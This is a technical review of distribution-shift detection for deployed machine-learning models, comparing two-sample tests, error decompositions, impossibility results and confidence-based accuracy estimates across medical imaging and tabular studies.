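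Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on unaltered data. The tests detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, in which the sixes lean differently, but this did not harm the digit classifier. The researchers also tested COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the source contained views from 0° to 175° and the target views from 180° to 355°, the tests clearly detected a shift, but the classifier remained accurate. When the researchers mixed the angles at random before splitting the data, the tests detected no shift. The tests were right about the data each time, but stopping the classifier because of a detected shift would have brought no benefit.

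Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the experiment, and their detection rates were within three to five percentage points of the published ones on average. They covered the KS and MMD tests on raw pixels and a KS test on random projections, but not the softmax test, which had performed best in the original experiment, so its result remains unchecked. They also reported results separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the original averages combine. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combination of image changes and missing classes on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. Neither KS test detected any adversarial shift on CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7%.

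### Subgroups of patients in retinal images

In 2024, Koch and colleagues studied the same question with a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from retinal images. They used 130,486 images from 31,805 patients in California. They simulated most shifts by drawing the whole target batch from a single subgroup of the source data. Such a shift changes only the mix of patients, so each image still resembles others in the source.

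A domain classifier did better overall than an MMD test with a learned kernel and the KS test on softmax outputs. The table shows how many images the classifier needed from each distribution.

| Target contains only | Share of source images | Training images | Test images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to grade | 0% | 100 | about 50 | 100% |
| Patients with co-morbidities such as cataract | 10% | 500 | 100 | 100% |
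| White patients | 11% | 100 | 500 | 100% |
| Patients of African descent | 8% | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Asian patients | 6% | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients | 69% | 2,000 | 500 | nearly 100% |
| Women | 60% | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

The softmax test matched the domain classifier on co-morbidities and needed no target images for training. Neither the softmax test nor the kernel test detected the shift to Latin American patients. With only 1,000 training images, the domain classifier detected the shift to women 4% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. The kernel test detected that shift 18% of the time. When there was no shift, all three tests raised alarms in roughly 5% of runs, matching the significance level.

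These rankings also depend on how well each test is built. When Koch and colleagues replaced the domain classifier's 50-layer network with a four-layer one, its detection rate for shifts in image quality fell from 100% to 18% with 1,000 training and 500 test images. They suspect that the domain classifier beat the learned kernel partly because engineers have far more experience training classifiers than kernels.

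The shift to images from women took the most data to detect, but it would hardly have mattered. The grading model was right for 88% of images from women and 87% of all images, and it found 66% of the cases that needed referral in both groups. It found only 54% of such cases among white patients, and the domain classifier detected the shift to white patients with very little training.

### Why the rankings disagree

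The softmax test performed best in Rabanser and colleagues' 2019 comparison, but the domain classifier did in Koch and colleagues' 2024 comparison, partly because it had more data. Rabanser and colleagues split one small sample between training and testing the classifier, while Koch and colleagues used up to 30,000 target images for training alone. A hospital that photographs both eyes of 50 patients a week would need almost six years to collect 30,000 images.

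The other reason is the kind of shift. Strong noise or a batch of only zeros changes a digit classifier's predictions, so the shift shows up in its outputs. A shift in patients' sex hardly changes the outputs of a model that grades retinopathy, because sex has little to do with the grade.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested this explanation on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. They varied the share of sick patients, of women or of images from each scanner, and compared the softmax test with MMD on image embeddings. The softmax test was clearly better when the prevalence of disease changed. When the share of women in chest X-rays changed, the softmax test detected less than 5% of shifts. With 250 mammography exams from a different mix of scanners, it detected 25%, while MMD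 detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

That exception also qualifies the older results, in which random weights had given the best kernel test. The best embeddings generally came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels and so keep details that the diagnosis does not require. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running the softmax test and MMD together, with a Bonferroni correction.­

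### Dilution

In many real shifts only some of the cases change, as when a hospital replaces one of its ten scanners. Let *e* be the share of target cases that come from a new distribution *R*, while the rest still follow the source distribution:

*Q* = (1 − *e*)*P* + *eR*

A mean embedding is an average, so μ_Q = (1 − *e*)μ_P + *e*μ_R. Subtracting this from μ_P gives

μ_P − μ_Q = *e*(μ_P − μ_R)

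and therefore

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *e* × MMD(*P*, *R*)

If only a tenth of the cases change, MMD is a tenth of what it would be if they all changed, and MMD² is a hundredth. With *n* cases in each batch and little or no shift, the chance variation in the estimate of MMD² is proportional to 1/*n*. To keep MMD² equally large relative to this variation, *n* has to grow roughly as 1/*e*², where *e* is the fraction of cases that change. If 50 images are enough when they all come from the new scanner, the test needs about 5,000 when only one in ten does.

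The rule applies to KS tests and domain classifiers as well as MMD. In a KS test, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves shrinks by the factor *e*, and so does the margin by which the best domain classifier beats chance, but the random variation in both falls only as 1/√*n*.

The reproduction by Pullu and colleagues fits the rule about as well as its coarse steps in sample size allow. For noise, the median p-value of the KS test on pixels fell below 0.05 at 50 images when all of them were noisy, at 200 when half were, and at 10,000 when a tenth were. The rule predicts 50, 200 and 5,000, but they tested no size between 1,000 and 10,000. For rotated and enlarged images, the test needed 200 images when all were affected. When a tenth were affected, it still failed with 10,000, and the rule predicts it would need 20,000.

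Dilution also explains part of the pattern in the retinal images. If a subgroup makes up a share *s* of the source and all of the target, the difference between the two distributions is (1 − *s*) times the difference between the subgroup and everyone else. This factor is 0.89 for white patients and 0.31 for Latin American patients. Even if both groups differed equally from the other patients, the shift to Latin American patients would take about eight times as much data to detect. The factor for women is 0.40, which is higher than for Latin American patients, so dilution alone cannot explain why the shift to women was the hardest to detect, and retinal images of women and men must also be very similar.

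The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose a new scanner starts work on the last day of a seven-day monitoring window. The window has seven times as many images as that day, but only a seventh of them come from the new scanner. The ratio of signal to chance variation is therefore 1/√7, or 38%, of what it would be in a test on the last day alone.

If each changed image is unmistakable on its own, outlier detection can reveal the shift with fewer images. When a new source supplies 10% of the images, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest outlier detection when only 10% of the data have changed. It does not help with a subgroup shift, in which every image looks familiar.

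### Natural shifts and newer embeddings

The 2019 rates were measured on simulated changes to tiny images, using networks of that time. More recent work has used shifts that arise when different people collect data in different places. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, a network trained on one collection of aerial photographs was 98.2% accurate on new images from that collection and 84.4% accurate on another collection. Some tests on the network's embeddings detected this shift in most windows of 16 images. One was the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distribution curves instead of taking the widest gap. Other tests, such as one based on the Hellinger distance, had low detection rates until the windows were larger. The ranking of the tests also changed with the network and the target collection.

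The sixteen-image result is less impressive than it sounds next to the older results, because every target image came from the new collection, with no unshifted images mixed in. The study's detection rate also counts alarms only in shifted windows, so a test with a lenient threshold would score well even if it constantly raised false alarms.

The natural shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 is subtler. Researchers later collected CIFAR-10.1 to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, but classifiers were still substantially less accurate on it. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) detects the shift using embeddings from contrastive training, which teaches a network to place similar images close together.

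A larger distance does not reliably mean a larger drop in performance. *TabMF* (2026) uses embeddings of whole data sets to measure the distance between source and target in nine tabular tasks. The rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy was 0.93, although with only nine tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.99. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, did not find this pattern when they compared tissue images from two hospitals with a reference set. MMD, a domain classifier and two other distances flagged both hospitals in batches of 5,000. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other, even though the second hospital's Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, was twice as large.

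### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these designs don't test *gradual change*, because they switch from the old data to the new all at once. Singh gradually raised the ages in census data over ten days, by 5 to 20 years in different runs. KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days, a domain classifier on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none. Only one of 14 features changed, which favours tests applied to each feature separately. MMD also raised fewer false alarms than intended, averaging at most 0.4 in 30 days without drift, when about 1.5 would be expected at level 0.05.

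Pullu and colleagues simulated sudden, gradual and recurring drift in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They changed only an artificial label they had added to the records, so their test was not label-free. When the drift was strong, MMD with random features raised alarms in 80% of the blocks of rows with drift and 3% of those without. When drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, MMD could not reliably distinguish blocks with drift from blocks without it. The KS test raised an alarm in every block, with or without drift, because some columns behaved like serial numbers and the reference came from the first rows of a table, a problem that image benchmarks do not have.

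*Dependence over time* is missing from benchmarks because researchers draw their samples at random. In a clinic, consecutive images often come from the same patient, scanner or operator. If images come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, a test of a mean at level 0.05 that treats them as independent gives false alarms about 24% of the time. So the 5% false alarm rate that Koch and colleagues measured would not hold for such images. Rabanser and colleagues named correlated data as an open problem.

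*Several simultaneous shifts* are usually easy to detect in the combinations that benchmarks use. Rabanser and colleagues found some of their highest detection rates when they combined image changes with missing classes. In practice, changes can also offset each other, as when clearer images hide a rise in prevalence. Comparisons between whole collections include many changes at once, but they cannot show which ones a test detected.

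*Alarms about harmless shifts* also go unpenalized, because these benchmarks count detecting any shift as a success. Suppose a hospital has two harmful and 20 harmless shifts a year. Test A detects 90% of both kinds, while test B detects 60% of the harmful shifts and 10% of the harmless. A benchmark would rank A first. In an average year, A would catch 0.6 more harmful shifts than B and cause 16 more needless investigations, so it is the better choice only if missing one harmful shift is worse than about 27 needless investigations.

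## Why can a detected shift be harmless and a harmful one go undetected?

A shift's effect on a model's accuracy depends on two things that tests on inputs don't measure: how often the model was already wrong about the kinds of cases that have become more common, and whether it now gets cases of the same kind wrong more often than before.

### Splitting a change in error into two terms

Let *r*_P(*x*) be the model's average loss on source cases with input *x*, and *r*_Q(*x*) its average loss on target cases with the same input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, these are error rates. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, go from source to target in two steps. They first change the inputs while keeping the old error rates, and then change the error rates as well:

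E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] = Σₓ [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)] *r*_P(*x*) + Σₓ *q*(*x*) [*r*_Q(*x*) − *r*_P(*x*)]

The *mix term* comes first and weights the change in each input's frequency by the old error rate. The *error-rate term* weights the change in each input's error rate by its new frequency. The sepsis screening model is wrong about 70% of source patients with a fever and 5% of the others, which gives these values in percentage points:

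| Shift | Mix term | Error-rate term | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (fevers double) | +13.0 | 0 | +13.0 |
| Label shift (outbreak) | +2.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Concept shift (virus causes most fevers) | 0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |

The −0.5 in the outbreak combines two large changes in opposite directions. The error rate falls from 70% to 51% among patients with a fever, because more of the alerts are now correct, but rises from 5% to 11% among the others. To find such differences, Singh and colleagues apply the split within subgroups. In their example, a model predicts readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, but the gap could be much larger for some patients. Their method needs labels from both hospitals.

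The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the error rates change first and the inputs second, the error-rate term for the outbreak is +0.6 and the mix term is +1.8. The total is 2.4 points in either order.

An analyst can estimate the mix term without target labels by weighting labelled source cases by density ratios, but only where source and target overlap. If a hospital for adults starts to admit children, its source data contain no children from which to estimate the model's old error rate for them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined without this overlap.

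Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by comparing error rates only on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both batches:

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)/[*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

Their split has three terms: the effect of moving from the source inputs to the shared ones at the old error rates, the effect of the change in error rates on the shared inputs, and the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target ones at the new error rates. The weights for the shared inputs come from a domain classifier. With batches of equal size, each source record is weighted in proportion to its estimated probability of being a target record, and each target record in proportion to its estimated probability of being a source record. Records that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct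 batch therefore count for little.

Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The split attributed much of the loss to changed error rates among people with the same recorded features. They had deliberately withheld education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they trained a new model with education included, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Without the education column, a test on the inputs could have detected the difference in education only through features correlated with it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that concept shifts are common in tabular data, often because variables are missing.

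### Two worlds with the same inputs

Unlabelled data do not determine the error-rate term. For example, suppose the inputs are symmetric about zero and the model predicts 1 for positive *x* and 0 for negative *x*. In one scenario, every label matches the model's prediction. In another, the labels of all positive inputs are reversed, so every label is 0. The inputs and predictions are the same in both scenarios, but the model's accuracy is 100% in the first and 50% in the second.

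An analyst who has only the inputs and the model can compute averages, confidence scores, embeddings, or the rate of disagreement with a second model. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds. If the source data came from the first world and the target data from the second, a test at level 0.05 would raise an alarm 5% of the time, regardless of sample size. An estimate of accuracy would also be the same in both worlds, so it would be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

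*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this pattern with tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions on new tables. Swapping the class labels of the target cases while leaving the inputs alone made accuracy collapse but did not change the detector's alarm rate. Changing the class frequencies instead barely affected accuracy, but the detector raised alarms wherever the inputs had changed substantially. On one data set, Covertype, the detector seemed to detect the swapped labels, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs.

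### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the covariate shift assumption, which may be reasonable if labels rarely reverse, is weaker than it looks. They studied *domain adaptation*, in which a learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data and must produce a model for the target.

In one example, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a small number and the target inputs are the even multiples. All source labels are 0 and all target labels are 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both distributions, so *P*(*y*|*x*) has not changed for any input. The inputs are almost impossible to tell apart with a KS test. With 1,000 possible values on each side, the two cumulative curves are never more than 0.001 apart, and a test at level 0.05 would need several million cases in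 each batch to detect the difference. A simple threshold model fitted to the source is still wrong about almost the entire target.

The proof of the general result again uses two worlds, this time with labellings that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, and the target error rates of any model it produces add up to 100% across the two. The model's target error rate is therefore at least 50% in at least one of them.

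Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions:

1. The input distributions are close, as measured by a distance *d* that compares their frequencies in regions where two models of the chosen class can disagree.
2. Some model in the class has a low error on both source and target. Let λ be the smallest sum of the two errors that any one model achieves.
3. The shift is a covariate shift.

Even under covariate shift, neither close input distributions nor a good joint model is enough on its own to guarantee success. Together they are enough, with or without covariate shift, because an earlier result shows that the error of any model in the class changes by at most λ + *d*. Here *d* measures the distance between the input distributions, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one model in the class achieves on both. An analyst can estimate *d* from unlabelled data, but estimating λ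 requires target labels. In the two-world example, *d* is zero and λ is 50% for threshold models. The error rises by 50 points, the most the bound allows.

These are worst-case theorems, so they don't show how often real shifts are this bad. But they apply to the reweighting method for estimating performance. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Among models that predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, the best has its threshold at 0.7 and is wrong only above 0.9. Now suppose the target inputs all lie above 0.9. Reweighting the source data to match them gives an estimated accuracy of 0%. If the target labels are 1, as in the source, the estimate is exactly right. If they are 0, the model is always right on the target data, and a monitor that relied on the estimate would switch it off. Ben-David and colleagues use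 this pair of cases to show that retraining on reweighted data can likewise correct a model's errors or make an accurate model fail.

Some methods train a network so that a domain classifier cannot distinguish its source embeddings from its target embeddings, but this does not solve the problem either. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* constructs a counterexample in which the embeddings are indistinguishable and the source error is low, but the target error is not. Cai and colleagues found the same problem in satellite images. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the loss attributed to a shift in the embeddings but increased the loss from changed error rates at the same embedding. Target performance was no better, so a shift test on these embeddings would have been falsely reassuring.

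### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Ben-David and colleagues ask whether one can learn a good model, whereas a monitor only has to judge an existing one. For an arbitrary classifier this turns out to be no easier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the source distribution and the target inputs determine its target accuracy only if, together with the assumptions about the shift, they determine *Q*(*y*|*x*) itself. Several assumptions achieve this or at least limit the damage:

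- Under covariate shift with full overlap, the error-rate term is zero and the mix term gives the whole change.
- Under label shift, the analyst can estimate the new class frequencies and reweight the source data by class, provided the classes meet the conditions described earlier.
- Under *sparse joint shift*, the outcome and a few features may change together, while the distribution of the remaining features, given those, stays the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves conditions under which this determines the target distribution.
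- If *d* and λ are both small, the error can't change much, although its exact value remains unknown.
- If engineers know the mechanism of the shift, for example a faulty sensor, they can reproduce it on labelled source data and measure the effect.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no single method of estimating accuracy works under all of these assumptions. For example, if fevers rise to 244 per 1,000 patients, accuracy is about 79% to 80% whether the cause is a covariate shift or an outbreak, but the Brier score is 0.087 after the covariate shift and 0.144 in the outbreak.

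Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the error caused by choosing the wrong assumption. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers use the service less, or because a failed database join has filled their activity counts with zeros. In the second case, the customers are no more likely to cancel than before. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Estimating it by reweighting assumes that the population changed. Estimating it by *optimal transport*, which matches target records to source records and carries over the source labels, assumes that the records changed but the outcomes did not. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

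| Cause | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join fails for half of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true, but did worse than using no method when it was false. When both causes occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate. The faults were simulated, but failed joins are common, and data pipeline logs can often reveal them when the feature values cannot.

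Even when an assumption is correct, learning may require too much data. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that, even under very strong assumptions about source and target, the total sample needed for learning grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examines empirically how the strength of covariate shift relates to that of concept shift, instead of assuming that there is no concept shift. If the two were reliably related in some field, measuring covariate shift from unlabelled data would give some information about concept shift, which those data can't show directly. An analyst would need labelled examples of past shifts to establish this relationship.

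### Shifts towards cases the model gets right

Harmless alarms are easier to explain. Let *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) be the density ratio. Since its average over the source is 1, the mix term equals

Σₓ *p*(*x*) [*w*(*x*) − 1] *r*_P(*x*) = Cov_P(*w*, *r*_P)

which is the covariance, over source cases, between how much more common an input has become and how often the model was wrong about it. A two-sample test responds to how much *w* varies, whatever it is correlated with. The mix term can be no larger in either direction than the standard deviation of *w* times that of *r*_P, so the size of a shift sets a ceiling on the harm from a changed mix and does not predict it. If the model is equally reliable everywhere, the ceiling is zero. The photographs of objects from new angles in COIL-100 and the differently slanted sixes in MNIST were detectable shifts of this harmless kind.

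If the covariance is negative, the shift improves the model's performance. Suppose that in summer only 5% of patients have a fever instead of 20%, and the risks given fever stay the same. The screening model's accuracy rises from 82% to 92%, because more patients have no fever and the model is rarely wrong about them. The PSI for this shift is 0.23, compared with 0.20 when fevers doubled and accuracy fell by 13 points. An analyst who ranked the two shifts by PSI would therefore investigate the harmless one first.

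But whether the summer was harmless depends on the metric. The Brier score improves from 0.080 to 0.056, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.60. Its sensitivity also falls, from 60% to 24%, because most of the remaining septic patients have no fever. A hospital that uses the model to find sepsis would call this a serious decline. The two-term split does not apply directly to AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of patients rather than averaging losses on single cases.

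### An experiment with chest X-rays

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a monitor can detect a change, whether the change reaches the model's outputs, and whether it makes performance worse. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers with the same architecture, each trained on a different hospital collection, and applied them to images from a third. They altered the images in 30 ways, using ten types of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, at three strengths each. They then used an MMD test to compare 200 altered images with 200 reference images. One version of the test used 64 principal components of the features in the network's last inner layer, and another used the *logits*, the raw scores for five findings.

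They also constructed changes that could not possibly matter. The last layer computes the logits *z* from 1,024 features *h* as

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

If *W*δ = 0, adding δ to the features leaves every logit the same. The matrix *W* had 18 rows, one for each output, but only 11 were independent, so such vectors δ form a 1,013-dimensional space. Badea and colleagues added one of these vectors at three sizes in each classifier. No output changed by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The monitor on the principal components flagged all six changes, and the logit monitor flagged none. The MMD values of these changes lay within the range that the altered images produced, so the changes were not unusually large.

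These changes exist only in the features, and perhaps no real X-ray would cause them. But the altered images give some reason to take them seriously. In a typical image condition, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that do not affect the five logits. The remaining 13% was still about 26 times the share expected for a random direction. The principal components also missed some changes. When the researchers chose a harmless direction outside the 64 components, the monitor raised no alarm in six trials.

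Across all image conditions and both classifiers, the component monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false alarms in one or two of every 30 windows. Some types of alteration hardly affected the Brier score, so the component monitor's higher alarm rate doesn't make it better.

Badea and colleagues tested which signals predict harm by fitting a simple regression from each signal to the change in Brier score. They fitted each regression on nine types of alteration and one classifier, then used it to predict the change for the tenth type in the other classifier. The average shift in predicted probabilities did best, with a mean absolute error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average harm seen in training. The two signals from the principal components did worse than this baseline, with errors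 of 0.0153 and 0.0164. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the average shift in probabilities, the average shift in logits, and the MMD on probabilities beat both this baseline and one based on the strength of the alteration.

The ranking changed when harm was defined by other metrics. The table shows each signal's prediction error divided by that of the training average, so a signal with a value below 1 predicts better than this baseline.

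| Signal | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in probabilities | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Average shift in logits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on principal components | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Learned error estimate | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

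The average shift in probabilities was the best predictor of the first three metrics and the worst of the last two. This is partly because the Brier score is computed from the probabilities, while AUROC depends only on their order. Raising all the logits for a finding by the same amount changes its probabilities and can harm calibration, but does not change its AUROC. MMD on probabilities was not the best predictor of any of the first three metrics, but it beat the baseline on all five, so it is a reasonable choice for a hospital that has not settled on one metric. Badea and colleagues planned only the Brier comparison as a formal test, so the other columns are descriptive.

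A signal can also predict harm without contributing to it. The part of the average feature change that could not affect the logits predicted the loss of AUROC slightly better than the part that could, with ratios of about 0.66 and 0.72. Stronger blur presumably increases both parts, so the part that cannot affect the logits still indicates how badly the image is degraded. It might not predict harm from shifts that have other causes.

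All 30 conditions in the study were artificial, and none involved new hospitals, scanners or patient groups. Both classifiers also fell short of the study's required average AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers decided to keep them after seeing these results. This doesn't affect the algebra behind the harmless feature changes, but better classifiers could produce a different ranking of signals. The learned error estimate explained only 6% to 8% of the variance in the errors on individual images, so its poor performance is weak evidence against methods that try to detect only harmful shifts.

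Badea and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other architectures, which reached AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The component monitor again flagged all six harmless feature changes, while the logit monitor flagged none. When they raised all logits by a constant, the logit monitor detected the four larger changes and the component monitor missed all six. The average shift in probabilities was again the best predictor of Brier harm, with a ratio of 0.40. Unlike in the main experiment, the signals from the principal components also beat the baseline, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, so their earlier failure may be specific to the two classifiers used there.

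## Can confidence and out-of-distribution scores warn of lost accuracy?

The average shift in predicted probabilities, which best predicted harm in the chest X-ray experiment, describes a whole batch, while confidence and out-of-distribution scores are computed for each input. A model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. An *out-of-distribution score* measures how different an input appears from the source data. A hospital can use either to hold back a doubtful prediction. Analysts also use them to estimate accuracy on a batch without labels, by averaging the values or counting those past a threshold. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the model's errors coincide with unusual inputs or low confidence, which nobody can check without labels.

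### One unusual case or an unusual batch

Suppose a hospital sets a threshold that flags the most unusual 5% of source cases. A single flag is weak evidence of a problem, because one in 20 ordinary cases gets one. Without a shift, the threshold would flag about 50 cases in a batch of 1,000, and it would flag 65 or more only about 2% of the time. So 65 flags justify an alarm about the batch, although most of the flagged cases are probably ordinary. Conversely, if one knee X-ray ends up among 1,000 chest X-rays, its score may be extreme, but a two-sample test will almost certainly miss it.

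A classifier computes a logit *z*ₖ for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ)/Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Let *h* be the features in the network's last inner layer, μ_c their average over source cases of class *c*, and *S* their covariance matrix around these averages. Four common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Unusual if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | maxₖ *p*ₖ | low |
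| Entropy | −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ | high |
| Energy | −ln Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) | high |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min_c (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c) | high |

The maximum softmax probability is the confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this simple score still competes with the best on standard benchmarks. With two classes, entropy ranks cases in the same order as confidence.

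Energy retains information that the softmax function removes. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) both give a confidence of 97.6% and an entropy of 0.13, because subtracting 3 from every logit does not change the probabilities. But the energy rises from −5.02 to −2.02, so the second case looks more unusual.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features normally vary together. In the earlier example of ear and forehead temperatures, both readings had a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation was 0.9. A patient two units above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2. A patient one unit above average in the ear and one below on the forehead has a squared distance of 20, because a high ear reading rarely comes with a low forehead reading.

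### Subgroup shifts without unusual cases

When the share of patients with a fever doubles from 20% to 40%, every patient is still of a kind the hospital has seen before. A shift towards any subgroup of the source data likewise adds no new kinds of input. If a subgroup makes up a share *s* of the source and all of the target, no kind of input can become more than 1/*s* times as common. A threshold that flags 5% of source cases will therefore flag at most 5%/*s* of target cases, whichever score is used.

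Women made up 60% of the retinal images in Koch and colleagues' study, so a threshold that flags 5% of all the images could flag at most 8.3% in a batch from women alone. If women's images are no more unusual than men's, it will still flag 5%. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images (2023)* concludes that methods for finding individual out-of-distribution images cannot detect subgroup shifts, and instead tests whether two groups of images differ systematically. Missing such a shift can be harmful, as the results for white patients in the retinal study showed.

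### From scores to an estimate of accuracy

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the *average confidence* on the target data. If a model is calibrated and its average confidence is 89%, it should be right 89% of the time. Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction in 2021, the *difference of confidences*, which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy on labelled source data. Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) in 2022, which works as follows:

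1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation data from the source, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence below which 10% of the validation cases fall, so that the share below this threshold equals the error rate. Here the threshold is the 10th percentile of confidence, say 0.70.
3. Count the share of deployed cases with a confidence below 0.70, say 18%.
4. Report the rest, 82%, as the estimated accuracy.

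Suppose also that the average confidence was 94% on the validation data and is 89% on the deployed cases. The three methods then give three different answers:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Exact if |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 89% | average confidence equals accuracy on the target |
| Difference of confidences | 90% − (94% − 89%) = 85% | the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same as on the source |
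| ATC | 100% − 18% = 82% | on the target, as many correct predictions fall below the threshold as wrong ones fall above it |

ATC estimates the number of errors as the number of cases below the threshold, here 0.70, even though some of those predictions are correct. The estimate is right if the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of wrong predictions above it. ATC chooses the threshold so that these two numbers are equal on the validation data, and assumes that they stay equal on new data.

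ATC can also be wrong when the model is calibrated on the target. If every deployed case had a confidence of 0.75 and the model were perfectly calibrated, its accuracy would be 75%. Average confidence would estimate this correctly, but ATC would estimate 100%, because no case falls below its threshold of 0.70.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on shifted images and texts. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data. The version of ATC in the table uses entropy instead of confidence.

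| Data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, added corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 classes, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

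ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of living things. An error of 11 points is too large for most monitors. Labelled examples of other shifts help only partly. Garg and colleagues used shifted images of familiar kinds to fit a regression line from the difference of confidences to true accuracy. On new kinds, the regression reduced that method's average error from 24 to 13 points, compared with 10 points for ATC without regression.

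They also proved that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in a simple artificial problem where a model relies partly on a misleading feature whose correlation with the label changes. In the same problem, ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of the other, reliable feature shrinks. The good results on photographs are therefore a pattern observed with certain networks and shifts, and a hospital cannot assume that it holds for its own.

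### Calibration under shift

Average confidence would be enough to estimate accuracy if models stayed calibrated under shift. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that deep networks calibrated on source data generally lose calibration under shift. On the satellite images, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 34 points before temperature scaling and by 13 points after.

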